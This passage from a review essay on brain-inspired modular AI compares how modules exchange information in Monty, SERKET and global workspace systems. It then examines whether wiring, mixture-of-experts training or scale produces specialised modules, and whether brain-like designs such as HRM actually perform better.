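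A single learning module produced these results, so they don't test the messages between modules. Leadholm and colleagues tested those messages in a separate voting experiment. They gave Monty a grid of neighbouring patches in one camera view, with a learning module for each patch, and let the system answer as soon as two modules had reached a conclusion. With more modules, the system needed far fewer steps and was about as accurate.

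Some of that saving would occur even without voting, because two of eight modules will usually finish sooner than both modules in a pair. The experiment did not separate this effect from the benefit of voting. All the modules were also of the same type and had the same kind of sensor. Leadholm and colleagues left voting between different senses, such as sight and touch, to future work, and no module built by an outside group took part. The experiment therefore did not test the protocol's main promise, that very different modules can work together.

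They also compared Monty with vision transformers, a standard kind of neural network for recognising images. For this comparison they fixed Monty's viewpoint, removed the noise and switched off the movements that test hypotheses. After learning from one view of each object, Monty named about 50% correctly, while a transformer trained from scratch on the same views named about 30%. After eight views Monty reached 88%, though its mean rotation error was still 46 degrees. A transformer that had already trained on 14 million images learned to name the objects about as quickly as Monty, but not to estimate their rotations. When the systems learned the objects one after another, Monty still recognised the earlier ones but the transformer forgot them.

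Training the transformer took about 528 million times as many arithmetic operations as training Monty, counting the transformer's training on the 14 million images. This comparison is harsh on the transformer, since a network needs such training only once and can then be used for many tasks. Monty must check more hypotheses as it learns more objects, so the computation needed for recognition grows in proportion to the number of objects it knows.

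Each system had other advantages too. The transformer saw the whole object in a single image, while Monty saw one patch at a time. But Monty's designers had built in the geometry of three-dimensional space, which the transformer had to learn from about a thousand images, without the altered copies usually added to a training set. The results support building in geometry and storing each object separately, and neither depends on the message format.

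The Thousand Brains Project's announcement, *Major Milestone Alert 🚨 Two new papers!*, claims that Monty "outperforms Vision Transformers". Leadholm and colleagues are more careful, and write that they are not trying to show Monty is superior to all learning systems. They did not test Monty on objects that move or change, objects made of other objects, or actions that alter the world. According to the project's *Brainstorming How to Demonstrate Benefits of Compositional Models* (2026), by January 2026 the team had worked on objects made of other objects but was still debating whether to write a paper about that work or spend the time developing Monty.

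### Exchanging probabilities

Monty's vote is a list of scored guesses. In SERKET, a framework for building robot software out of statistical models, modules send proper probabilities instead. SERKET also uses these probabilities to train the modules. Nakamura, Nagai and Taniguchi (2017) designed it to avoid deriving new equations every time they combined two models. Neighbouring modules share a hidden variable, which neither can observe directly, such as the category of the object in a robot's hand. They exchange only their probabilities for that variable.

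Let $z$ be the category, $o$ what the robot sees, hears and feels, and $c$ what a second module knows about the situation. The modules combine their views by multiplying:

$$P(z \mid o, c) \propto P(z \mid o)\,P(z \mid c)$$

Say there are three categories: spray can, salad dressing and soft toy. One exchange goes like this:

1. From its sensors, the object module gives the categories probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and sends these numbers to the second module.
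2. The second module relates objects to the motions people make with them. It uses the numbers to improve its record of which objects go with which motions. Someone has just poured from the object, so it sends back 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1.
3. The object module multiplies the two lists to get 0.05, 0.32 and 0.01, then divides by their sum, 0.38. The result is 0.13 for the spray can, 0.84 for the dressing and 0.03 for the toy.
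4. It picks a category at random with these probabilities, most likely the dressing, and adjusts its own model of how dressings look, sound and feel.

The last step may let the object module recognise the bottle next time, even if nobody pours from it. The modules repeat the exchange until their categories stabilise.

Multiplying the two modules' probabilities is exact only if all the categories are equally common and the modules' evidence is independent once the category is known. Suppose 60% of the objects are dressings and 20% belong to each of the other categories. Both modules' probabilities already reflect this, so the product counts it twice. Dividing each product by its category's frequency and rescaling gives 0.30, 0.64 and 0.06, which lowers the probability of a dressing from 0.84 to 0.64. The second module's reply may also depend partly on what the object module sent it, in which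 case the product counts some of the object module's evidence twice.

Some variables have too many possible values for a module to list them all. A speech recogniser, for example, sends a few likely sentences instead of a probability for every possible one, and the receiving module picks the sentence that best fits its own information. This lets a developer use an off-the-shelf recogniser that outputs only its best guesses.

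Nakamura and colleagues tested the framework on a robot's recordings of objects and of people's movements, without giving it the correct categories. Alone, the object module sorted 72% of the objects correctly and the motion module sorted 98% of the motions. When a third module connected them, the scores rose to 94% and 100%, the same as a model the team had built as one piece. The object module's mistakes also changed: alone, it wrongly grouped shampoo bottles with things that looked similar, but once connected, it wrongly grouped them with dressings, because people pour both.

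A second experiment connected a speech recogniser to a module that sorted objects. Accuracy rose from 64% to 74% for speech recognition, slightly below the undivided model's 77%, and from 80% to 94% for object sorting. The system also began to join short words to their neighbours, as in "bottleof".

In *Neuro-SERKET*, Taniguchi, Nakamura and colleagues (2019) extended the framework to neural networks and to more kinds of connection. They paired 3,000 images of handwritten digits with recordings of the same digits spoken in Japanese, and again gave no labels. A neural network compressed each image to ten numbers, and a second module sorted the results into ten groups. An off-the-shelf speech recogniser turned the recordings into syllables, and a fourth module sorted the syllables. They then switched on the connections one after another.

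| Connections in use | Images sorted correctly | Words sorted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 27.4% |
| Recogniser and word sorter | 62.0% | 91.8% |
| The same, plus image network and image sorter | 63.7% | 91.8% |
| All, including image sorter and word sorter | 91.0% | 93.7% |

Almost all of the improvement for images came from the connection to the words. Two digits may look alike but sound different, and the word sorter could pass that difference on to the image sorter. The image sorter assigned each image to a group and sent the group's centre to the image network, which learned to produce numbers close to that centre. So the messages gradually changed what the network's ten numbers meant.

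The main part of the program that joined the modules was only 21 lines long, but the task was small, with ten clear-cut categories that both senses could identify. Taniguchi and colleagues acknowledge that the framework relies heavily on multiplying probabilities, an approximation whose limits still need theoretical and experimental study.

SERKET takes very little from the brain. Taniguchi and colleagues compare deciding how variables depend on each other to designing the connections of the cortex, but no anatomical finding determines these dependencies. A designer could base them on a brain reference architecture, so that two modules share a variable only where the corresponding circuits connect. *A Whole Brain Probabilistic Generative Model* (2021) proposes combining modules in this framework into a model of the whole brain. The 2019 robot prototype used Neuro-SERKET but covered very few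 of the brain's functions.

### A workspace that every module can read

In SERKET, the designer decides in advance which modules share a variable. A global workspace leaves more of this open, because any module can write to a common space and all of them can read it. The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed the idea to explain consciousness. In his theory, the brain has many specialised processes working in parallel and a workspace that can hold very little at a time. The processes compete to put their information there (the selection step), and the workspace then sends the winning information to all of them (the broadcast step).

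*Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) illustrates the theory with an experiment in which people watch a video of a ball game, count one team's passes, and often fail to notice a gorilla. The instruction to count has gone out to every process, so information about the passes wins the competition to enter the workspace. Some part of the visual system may register the gorilla, but that information doesn't reach the workspace, so the viewer can't report it. An engineer can use this architecture whether or not human brains work this way, which is a question for experiments on people.

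In 2021, VanRullen and Kanai proposed a version of the shared workspace for artificial networks. Separately trained networks for vision, language and other abilities would each translate information into and out of a shared code. Connecting every pair of ten modules directly would take 90 one-way translators. With a shared code, 20 are enough, because each module needs only one into the code and one out of it.

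VanRullen's group in Toulouse has since built such systems. Bertin-Johannet, Scipio and colleagues (2026), in *An Attention Mechanism for Robust Multimodal Integration in a Global Workspace Architecture*, connected pretrained networks that they did not change any further. A small encoder turns the output of network $i$ into a list of numbers $g_i$, which has the same length for every network. The workspace then holds a weighted mixture:

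$$z = \tanh\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i g_i\Big)$$

The weights $\alpha_i$ are positive and add up to 1, and $\tanh$ keeps every number between −1 and 1. To broadcast $z$, a decoder for each network turns it back into that network's own code.

To choose the weights, the system first mixes all the inputs equally. It then scores each input by comparing a transformed version of it with a transformed version of the mixture, and gives higher-scoring inputs more weight. If three inputs score 3, 0 and 0, their weights are about 0.91, 0.045 and 0.045. Unlike the losing inputs in Baars's theory, the low-scoring inputs here still contribute a little.

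The encoders and decoders learn a code for the workspace by training on several goals at once, and nobody specifies what its numbers mean. The system must be able to reconstruct from the workspace the inputs that went in and predict the ones that did not. Translating an input into another type and back must return the original, and different descriptions of the same thing must get similar codes. Changing the weight given to each input changes what the workspace does. *Multimodal Dreaming* (2025) used a similar workspace for learning by trial and error. Giving the image a weight of 0 and a list of attributes a weight of 1 made the system draw a picture from the attributes alone.

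Bertin-Johannet and colleagues tested whether a small selector could cope with unreliable inputs without retraining the rest of the system. The system received simple coloured shapes, each as an image, a text and a list of attributes. They trained the workspace on clean examples and froze it, along with classifiers that read a shape's colour, size and other attributes from the workspace. They then added noise to two of the three inputs at a time and trained only the selector.

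The selector had 4,544 trainable parameters, compared with 92,578 and 113,340 in two rival systems that the team retrained end to end on the noisy data. The workspace system outperformed both at most noise levels not used in training. A selector trained on only one of the five classification tasks helped just as much with the other four. In another test, one type of input was always noisy during training but could be the only clean one afterwards, and accuracy fell by less than 5%. The selector could handle this change because it scores every input by the same rule, and the shared code makes the inputs comparable.

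In a further experiment, Bertin-Johannet and colleagues trained the selector and the workspace together to predict film genres from posters and plot summaries, with no added noise. The system scored 65.34 on macro-F1 with learned weights and 60.41 with random weights. Macro-F1 gives every genre equal importance and penalises both missed and wrongly assigned genres. The best earlier system in their comparison scored 63.30, but they warn against ranking the systems by these numbers, partly because their workspace had used the correct genres as a third type of input during training. The comparison with random weights is more informative because the rest of the design stayed the same.

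The saving in size is also smaller than it looks from the selector alone. For the noisy version of the film task, the selector had 0.06 million parameters, but the workspace system had 7.98 million outside the pretrained networks, more than the 4.48 and 5.01 million of its rivals. The small selector helps a developer who already has the workspace when only the conditions change.

These experiments test selection more than a full workspace, because the inputs were still images and fixed texts, which the system mixed once before giving an answer. *Hypothesis on the Functional Advantages of the Selection-Broadcast Cycle Structure* (2025) argues that much of the theory's value for robots comes from repetition. Each broadcast changes what the modules do next, and therefore what competes for the workspace afterwards. The selector could in principle run over many steps, but Bertin-Johannet and colleagues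 leave that to later work. In 2026, another team built a workspace into pretrained language models, as *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* reports.

### Fixed and learned meanings

The table sets the three interfaces side by side, taking the workspace of Bertin-Johannet and colleagues as the example of its kind.

| | Cortical Messaging Protocol | SERKET and Neuro-SERKET | Global workspace |
|---|---|---|---|
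| What is sent | features or objects at a pose, with confidence | probabilities or samples for a shared variable | a list of numbers in a learned code |
| Who receives it | the modules that the designer connects | the modules that share the variable | every module with a decoder |
| What stays private | learned models | a module's data and the way it learns | each network's own code |
| What comes from the brain | a theory of cortical columns and their connections | a loose analogy | a psychological theory of consciousness |
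| What a new module needs | to follow the written format | to send and use probabilities for the same categories | a trained encoder and decoder |

Someone who reads a CMP message can see that a module has inferred a mug 30 cm in front of the body, and can check whether the mug is there. They can also write a replacement module from the documentation. But every message must describe something at a location. This format suits physical objects such as mugs, but it's hard to say what pose a module should send for a promise or a price. The Thousand Brains Project believes that abstract ideas also have locations in some kind of space, but its published tests cover only physical objects. A developer can add an optional feature to the message, but other modules can't use it until someone programs or trains them to do so.

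The workspace code can carry any information that helps with training, including distinctions nobody has a word for. But none of its 32 or 512 numbers means anything on its own. A developer can decode the numbers into an image, but the image may leave out some of the information in the code. This hidden information is one source of leakage, in which an interface passes information that its stated meaning doesn't include. A new network also can't join the workspace until someone has trained an encoder and a decoder for it.

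SERKET fixes the form of a message and lets the modules learn its content. Anyone can read a message that gives category 7 a probability of 0.84. But when the modules sort things without labels, the number 7 only identifies a group they formed together, and a replacement module trained elsewhere may use the number 2 for the same things.

Learned codes are probably closer to what brains do, if the account of the reflex and the eye is roughly right. Of the three designs, Monty is based on the most detailed neuroscience, but its messages least resemble the signals between brain regions. Its designers gave up some of that resemblance so that people could read the messages and other developers could build compatible modules.

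## Whether the wiring between modules determines what each module does

Designers who connect modules only where anatomists have found axons usually hope that the modules will divide the work as brain regions do. Monty doesn't depend on this, because its programmers decide what a learning module does. In a system that learns its division of labour, the training data, the size of the modules and the training procedure could matter as much as the wiring, or more.

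### Two modules and two digits

Béna and Goodman tested the assumption in a deliberately small network. They first posted the work in 2021, and the current version appeared in *Nature Communications* in January 2025. The network has two modules of 25 artificial neurons, each densely connected inside. Each module receives an image of one handwritten digit. If one digit is odd and the other even, the network must output the first digit. Otherwise it must output the second. For 4 and 7 the answer is 4, and for 4 and 8 it is 8. The network must also report the other digit, which keeps the two equally important.

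This task is easy to divide between the modules. Each can recognise its own digit and send the other a single bit indicating whether the digit is odd or even. Béna and Goodman varied how many of the 625 possible connections in each direction were present, from one to all of them.

They measured specialisation in three ways:

- Probing: they froze the trained network and trained a small new network to read each digit from the activity of one module.
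- Ablation: they trained one reader on both modules, silenced a module, and checked which digit the reader could no longer recognise.
- Correlation: they held one digit fixed, changed the other, and checked how far the module's activity changed.

Each score is rescaled so that 0 means no link between a module and a digit and 1 means a perfect one. If $\bar M(m,k)$ is the rescaled score of module $m$ for digit $k$, the specialisation of the network is

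$$F = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big|\big[\bar M(0,0)-\bar M(0,1)\big]-\big[\bar M(1,0)-\bar M(1,1)\big]\Big|$$

Suppose the probe reads a module's own digit correctly 91% of the time and the other module's digit 55% of the time. Guessing would be right 10% of the time, so the rescaled scores are 0.9 and 0.5. If the other module also scores 0.9 on its own digit and 0.5 on the other, $F$ is 0.4. $F$ would be 1 if each module held perfect information about its own digit and none about the other.

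Even when the structural measure $Q$ was above 0.4, which counts as very modular, the modules specialised only weakly. All three measures of specialisation rose steeply only as $Q$ approached its maximum of 0.5. In a network of this size, a $Q$ of 0.4 still allows about 69 connections each way, while 0.49 allows about six. Béna and Goodman wrote in an earlier version of the paper that structural modularity does not guarantee specialisation "except at extreme levels". With more connections, each module came to hold information about both digits, although one bit would have been enough, because training rewarded only correct answers and did not discourage extra traffic between the modules.

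### What did make the modules specialise

Specialisation depended heavily on the inputs. It fell sharply when both modules saw both images. It also fell when the two digits tended to be equal, since recognising one then reveals a lot about the other. It rose when Béna and Goodman replaced the digits with letters and drew each module's letters from a different set, which is closer to giving one module sight and the other hearing.

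When both modules had access to both images, the number of neurons determined whether they specialised. They did so once neither was big enough to recognise two digits alone. A shared output stage also encouraged specialisation. With separate outputs, the network used the answer from the more confident module, which was often the same module every time, while the other supplied context. The three measures can't detect this kind of division of labour.

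Specialisation also changed from moment to moment. In densely linked networks it collapsed as soon as the modules began to communicate. When only one digit had appeared, the module whose own digit was still missing began to specialise in the one that was present. A module's function therefore depended partly on its current input, which makes it hard to label each box in a diagram with a single function.

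Béna and Goodman conclude that neuroscientists who observe structural modularity should not infer that the modules do different jobs. They acknowledge that their networks are small, solve simple tasks and learn by one method, and that $Q$ may not be the best measure of structure. *On the Specialization of Neural Modules*, a theoretical study of linear networks, also concludes that a modular architecture does not guarantee that the modules specialise, although it does guarantee that they can be combined.

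If wiring alone does not determine what each module does, developers who copy a connectivity map and train the whole system at once cannot count on the functions of the brain regions appearing. The brain reference architecture is less exposed to this problem because designers assign the computations in advance. The risk returns when developers replace the hand-written stubs with learned components and train them together. An interface labelled "TD error" could then carry other useful information as well, making the label inaccurate.

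The experiment also suggests that the main anatomical facts worth copying are which inputs reach each module, how large each module is, and how much each connection can carry. The axon counts in a brain information flow therefore matter as well as its arrows.

### Specialisation would help, but training doesn't find it

Two modules and two digits may be too simple a test. For *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?* (2022), Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie trained about 20,000 models of several types on artificial data with up to 32 rules. Each rule was a calculation to perform on the input, in most cases a weighted sum with its own weights, and the data specified which rule applied to each input. Every modular system had as many modules as rules, so each module could specialise in a different rule.

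The experimenters compared four systems. The first was one undivided network. In the second, each module gave an answer and a confidence, and the system weighted the answers by confidence. The third set the weights from the rule alone, so irrelevant details of the input could not affect them. In the fourth, the experimenters assigned one module to each rule.

The fourth system performed best most often, and its advantage was largest when there were many rules. The second generally beat the undivided network, but often by a small margin, and with few rules the undivided network did about as well or better. The third did better than the second but fell well short of the fourth. So specialised modules helped and the networks could represent them, but training on the task alone didn't produce them. Mittal and colleagues did not tune each system's settings, and they gave every model unlimited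 fresh data, so a careful engineer might narrow the gap.

### Module collapse

Part of the shortfall came from module collapse, in which a few modules do most of the processing and others go unused. In one example from Mittal and colleagues, one module never ran and another handled two rules. The collapse worsened as the number of rules increased.

Collapse reinforces itself once it starts. *Robust Experts* (2025) describes how random starting values make the router favour some modules before training begins. Those modules receive more examples and improve faster, so the router chooses them even more often. As an early remedy, Kirsch, Kunze and Barber (2018), in *Modular Networks*, kept each example's assignment to modules fixed for many training steps before reconsidering it, so that every module had time to specialise. On a small collection of English text, their system predicted words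 better with one module chosen from 15 than an ordinary network did with three modules running all the time. On images, however, the modules raised accuracy on the training set but not on new pictures.

Most large mixture-of-experts models use a penalty instead. For $N$ experts it is usually proportional to

$$L = N\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i P_i$$

where $f_i$ is the share of the input that goes to expert $i$ and $P_i$ is the average probability that the router gives it. With four experts, $L$ is 1 if all receive equal shares and 4 if one receives everything. Adding this term to the training objective spreads the work, but *Hierarchical Mixture-of-Experts with Two-Stage Optimization* (2026) warns that it can pull against the task itself and limit final quality.

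Even when the work is spread across all the modules, they may not specialise. Mittal and colleagues found that choosing modules at random avoids collapse completely but produces no specialisation. Balancing can even prevent specialisation. According to *Seeing but Not Thinking* (2026), early systems calculated the balancing penalty over small batches of text, often from a single domain. A batch of chemistry would then have to be divided equally among the experts, so none could become the chemistry expert. Newer models calculate the balance over a much larger batch, or adjust the router separately from the main training. On image classification, *Mixture-of-Experts Models in Vision* (2026) found that balancing prevented collapse and that most experts still came to handle one or two classes.

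*EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) reports a more striking improvement. The method is based on the idea that the words in a document usually concern one subject. For each document, the router picks a pool of experts without using subject labels, and every word in the document must use experts from that pool. Pool size varies randomly between documents so that the model learns to work with pools of any size. Wang and colleagues trained a model with 14 billion parameters and 128 experts on a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), alongside a standard model with the same architecture and data.

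They then deleted all but the experts most relevant to a subject. With a quarter of the experts left, EMO lost about 1 percentage point of accuracy and the standard model lost about 10. With an eighth left, the losses were about 3 and 15. Groups of experts had formed around things like prepositions and proper names in the standard model, and around subjects such as health and US politics in EMO.

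The full model scored between 0.8 and 1.9 points lower than the standard one on four of the five sets of tests and 0.4 higher on the fifth, so Wang and colleagues are nearly right to say that the two match. That is a small loss for a designer who needs separable parts. The comparison is also a good test of whether wiring determines what each module does, because the two models had identical connections and differed only in how training used them. What reached each expert during training determined its job, much as the inputs did in Béna and Goodman's small network.

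### Brain-like groups in networks that nobody divided

Copying the wiring may be neither sufficient nor necessary to produce a division of labour. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) looked for brain-like specialisation in six language models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, from the Mistral, Qwen, OLMo and Llama families. None of these models has built-in modules for different kinds of thinking.

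In people, largely separate brain networks support language, formal reasoning, reasoning about physical objects and reasoning about other minds. Han and colleagues assembled 46 tasks across these four domains. Each task consists of pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers. For example, "The keys on the table" should continue with "are", and "The key on the table" with "is".

To find the neurons that matter for a task, one could run the first problem, replace a single neuron's activity with its value from the second problem, and see how far the answer shifts. But the models have between 1.3 and 2.5 million such neurons each, so this would take millions of runs. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once. It gives neuron $i$ the score

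$$a_i = \big(z_i^{\text{original}} - z_i^{\text{alternative}}\big)\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i}$$

where $z_i$ is the neuron's activity and $L$ measures how strongly the model prefers the original answer to the alternative. The derivative shows how much $L$ would change if the neuron's activity changed slightly. Say one neuron has an activity of 2.0 for "keys" and 0.5 for "key", with a derivative of 0.4. Its score is 0.6. Another neuron might respond very differently to the two words, with a gap of 3.0, but have a derivative of only 0.01 because nothing later in the network uses it to choose the verb. Its score is 0.03. The method treats the network as if it were linear over the whole gap, so the scores are approximate.

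For each task, Han and colleagues selected the 0.1% of neurons estimated to matter most. They measured the overlap between two tasks as the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either. To test the estimates, they intervened while a model worked on one task, giving the neurons that mattered most for a different task the activity those neurons would have had on the alternative problem. The table shows the average results.

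| Domain | Tasks | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy lost within domain (points) | Accuracy lost in other domains (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 |
| All | 46 | 12.9% | 3.0% | 25.9 | 2.5 |

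All six models showed the pattern. A clustering program given only the overlaps, without the domain names, also recovered the four groups fairly well.

In the smallest model, each set has 1,311 neurons. An overlap of 12.9% between two sets means about 300 shared neurons, and 3.0% means about 76. Two random sets would share one or two. Tasks from different domains therefore share far more neurons than chance would produce, though far fewer than tasks from the same domain.

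### How far the result can be trusted

The groups might reflect vocabulary, since physical problems mention objects and social problems mention people. Han and colleagues used four measures of how similar the tasks' wording was, and none recovered the four domains as well as the neurons did. Belonging to the same domain still predicted overlap after they controlled for each measure.

Han and colleagues also ran the analysis on the smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. It solved both problems in a pair 77% of the time for language but only 3% to 9% of the time in the other domains. Guessing would give 25% there, but the model tended to prefer the same answer to both versions. Overlap within domains was still 2.7 times the overlap between them, but the effect was much less consistent than in the large models and almost vanished when the language tasks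 were left out. They conclude that the four-way division depends on the model being able to do the tasks.

The control makes it unlikely that the method finds four domains in every network. It is weaker evidence that ability causes the division, because GPT-2 is also some 200 to 1,000 times smaller than the other models. Attribution patching is also likely to give weak results when a model gives the same answer to both problems, because there is no successful computation to locate. Following one large model through its training would be a better test.

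The size of the effect depends on two choices. The first is the cutoff, because the domains separate clearly only among a small number of very important neurons. With the top 0.05% of neurons, overlap within domains is 5.4 times the overlap between them, but with the top 5% it is only 1.4 times. Some of this fall is inevitable, because large sets overlap more. But in the one model where Han and colleagues varied the cutoff for the interventions, changing the top 5% lowered performance by 43 points within domains and 17 across them.

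Second, Han and colleagues disabled each neuron by replacing its activity with its value for the opposite answer, which pushes the model towards a mistake. Setting the neurons to zero or to their average activity, which is closer to the effect of an injury, reduced the losses within domains to between 1.5 and 8.5 points in the same model. Losses were still larger within domains than across them, but the model could evidently solve most problems without the neurons. In the main experiment, the difference between losses within and across domains was also not statistically significant for social reasoning.

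Many of the 46 tasks have never been tested on people in a scanner. Han and colleagues assigned them to brain networks based on what those networks generally do, and describe the assignments as well-motivated hypotheses. They also cite earlier studies with less clear results. One located language neurons in language models but had mixed results with reasoning, and another found only some separation between grammar-like skills and everything else.

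### Modules that single neurons don't reveal

Counting neurons can also miss a real division of function. Suppose a network keeps one quantity, $a$, for task A and another, $b$, for task B, but the activity of its first neuron is $a+b$ and that of its second is $a-b$. Silencing either neuron ruins both tasks. But subtracting the average of the two activities from each neuron leaves $b$ and $-b$, which removes the information for task A and keeps all of it for task B. The network has two separate functions, but they occupy combinations of neurons instead of individual ones.

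Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, searched for such combinations. As proof, they required the double dissociation that neurologists look for, in which one injury impairs only the first ability and another impairs only the second. They trained small recurrent networks on 11 tasks from cognitive psychology and examined two unrelated ones, responding in the direction opposite to a signal and reporting which of two signals is stronger.

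In networks whose neurons used the softplus response curve, removing groups of neurons produced a clear double dissociation, with a score of 0.59. In networks that used tanh, another common curve, the score was 0.00, but it rose to as much as 0.47 when Saha and colleagues removed combinations of neurons. Changing the response curve was enough to determine whether individual neurons specialised, which is another reason not to infer functions from a wiring diagram.

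They found a similar separation between grammar and meaning in language models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. This evidence is weaker, because they checked whether each combination grouped similar sentences together and did not disable anything. Their method also searches for a way to split the network, so it may find a split that the network hardly uses. Still, Han and colleagues' neuron counts could understate how separate the domains are.

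These groups of neurons are evidence of functional modularity, but a developer could not remove or replace them as modules. The important neurons for all four of Han and colleagues' domains sit mostly in the same middle and late layers, and no agreed interface separates them. Han and colleagues also did not trace what the groups send each other, which they suggest for later research.

### A target for designers, or something that happens anyway

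Han and colleagues' result can be read as support for brain-like design. Evolution and training on text are very different processes, so if both produce the same division of labour, that division is probably a good one. Han and colleagues suggest that it keeps different kinds of computation from interfering with each other. The division can't be just a way to save energy, as some neuroscientists have proposed for the brain, because the models' training doesn't penalise active neurons.

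The agreement is less independent than the separate evolution of wings in bats and birds, though, because the models learned from an enormous amount of text that people wrote. People may write about objects, feelings and sums in ways that reflect how their own minds divide the work.

On the other reading, designers don't need to build in the division, because a capable network develops it without help. Something similar may happen in the brain. MIT's *How nature organizes itself, from brain cells to ecosystems* describes a model in which grid cells, which track position, form distinct modules without a genetic plan for where each module goes. The model needs only gradual variation in the cells' properties and interactions between neighbouring cells.

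Choosing between these readings would require comparing models that are equally large and equally well trained but differ in how modular they are. Han and colleagues leave the link between modularity and performance to future work. Systems built with brain-like experts offer a more direct test. A designer may also want separate parts for reasons other than performance, such as inspecting or replacing them, and the groups that form on their own don't make that possible.

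Both readings are about which jobs a system should separate. The six language models developed a roughly brain-like division of jobs without any of the brain's long-range connections, so their success is at most a reason to copy that division.

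## Whether copying the brain makes systems work better

A capable network can develop a roughly brain-like division of jobs through training alone, so designers need a reason to expect that copying the brain will work better. The usual argument is that they should look for designs close to the brain's layout. It rests on three premises, each partly true but weaker than the argument needs: the brain is a working general intelligence, the space of possible designs is too large to search blindly, and the brain's layout is part of why it works. Since 2025, several teams have built brain-inspired systems, and they or their critics have removed the brain-inspired parts to see what was lost.

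### The argument and its premises

The brain proves that general intelligence is physically possible and can run on about 20 watts, but not that the brain's design is the only one that works or the easiest to engineer. Salatiello, drawing on the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, notes that the human genome holds about 1 gigabyte, while a full list of the brain's connection strengths would take about 200,000 times as much. Genes therefore can't specify each connection. They can only supply compact rules, and development and learning determine the rest. This favours copying the routes between regions over copying detailed wiring, because the routes are much the same from person to person and a compact rule could specify them.

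The premise about search is true of blind search, but engineers don't search blindly. If a share $p$ of some class of designs works and each trial takes effort $c$, finding a good one takes an average effort of $c/p$. Suppose one design in a million works overall, but one in a thousand works among designs that resemble the brain. Copying the brain then reduces the average effort by a factor of a thousand. Engineers, however, start from a system that already works, try changes on small versions and let training set the parameters. If one in 200 of their changes leads to a good design, at the same effort per trial, their search takes a fifth of the effort of the brain-guided one. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. Yamakawa compares copying the brain with trying every combination of learning algorithms, the comparison most favourable to copying.

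The premise about layout is the hardest to assess, because the need to save space, energy and time on long axons helped shape the brain's layout. Natural selection could also only modify living, functioning animals, so some routes may survive because removing them would have been fatal at some intermediate stage. Salatiello cites simulations in which a penalty on connections was enough to make networks modular, even though their task never changed, so the brain may be modular partly because this reduces wiring.

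The same review also contains evidence for the other side. Networks trained to favour short connections broke tasks into subtasks, and modular networks forgot less when they learned several skills in turn. So a constraint that seems irrelevant to a computer can have useful side effects. But a designer can get those effects by adding a penalty for long connections to the training objective, without knowing which brain regions connect to each other. Moving data between chips also takes time and energy, but there's no reason why the most efficient layout for a data centre should match the brain's.

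### How much structure to build in

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that methods that use growing computing power have repeatedly beaten methods that build in human knowledge. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers first tried to encode how they thought people solved the problem. This helped for a while, but then progress stalled, and methods based on larger-scale search and learning overtook the earlier ones. If the pattern holds, dividing a system by hand into modules based on brain regions will help when the system is small but hold it back when it is large.

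Salatiello replies that scaling is expensive, damages the environment and has nearly used up the public text on the internet. These are reasons to want an alternative, but they don't show that copying the brain is a good one. A better reply is that some built-in structure has stayed useful as systems have grown. Convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter across an image, were inspired by the visual cortex and dominated computer vision for years. The network learned what each filter should detect. Sutton's argument applies less to a brain-inspired design that fixes only which modules can exchange signals than to one that also fixes what the signals mean.

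Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues, in *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (2017), took a position between the two, treating biological plausibility as a guide and not a strict requirement because engineers care only about what works. Neuroscience can suggest new algorithms, and evidence that the brain uses an existing algorithm can make it more credible as a part of general intelligence. Their main successes, such as replaying stored experiences to learn from them again, came from borrowing the brain's algorithms, not its wiring. Salatiello, who looks to the brain for the functions that modules should have, comes close to the same view and calls it uncertain whether closer agreement with the brain's algorithms and physical structure would bring clear practical advantages. Interfaces belong to those two levels, where the benefit of copying the brain is less certain than it is for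 functions.

### A slow module and a fast one

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, built a puzzle-solving network (HRM) on three observations about the brain. Higher areas of the cortex integrate information over longer periods than lower ones, the levels work at different speeds, and feedback loops refine the result. HRM accordingly has a fast low-level module $f_L$ and a slow high-level module $f_H$, each with its own internal state:

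$$z_L^i = f_L\big(z_L^{i-1},\, z_H^{i-1},\, x\big)$$

$$z_H^i = \begin{cases} f_H\big(z_H^{i-1},\, z_L^{i}\big) & \text{if } i \text{ is a multiple of } T\\ z_H^{i-1} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $x$ is the encoded puzzle. In the published experiments $T$ was 2, so the fast module ran twice and the slow one ran once in each cycle. The system repeated this cycle before reading an answer from the slow state. An outer loop then repeated the whole pass up to 16 times, each time starting from the final states of the previous pass. During training, the system compared its answer with the correct one after every pass.

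HRM's two modules have the same internal design and size. Before training, they differ only in their inputs and how often they run, so HRM comes unusually close to testing a brain-inspired interface separately from brain-inspired modules.

HRM has 27 million parameters and learned each type of puzzle from about 1,000 examples, in some cases supplemented with shuffled or rotated copies. It solved 55% of very hard sudokus and found the shortest path in 74.5% of large mazes. An ordinary transformer of the same size solved none of the sudokus or mazes. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of grid puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples, HRM scored 40.3% and the transformer scored 21%.

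This comparison changed several things at once, because the transformer had neither the two modules nor the outer loop. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI benchmark, tested them separately in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. HRM scored 32% on hidden puzzles, which the foundation considered impressive for such a small model. The team then replaced the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size and kept everything else, including the outer loop. The transformer scored within about 5 percentage points of HRM, even though it had not been tuned and used less computation. Going from one pass through the outer loop to two, by contrast, added 13 points, and going from one to eight doubled the score. Most of the benefit came from the extra passes during training. A model trained with up to 16 passes scored more than 15 points higher than one trained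 with a single pass, even when both had only one pass to answer.

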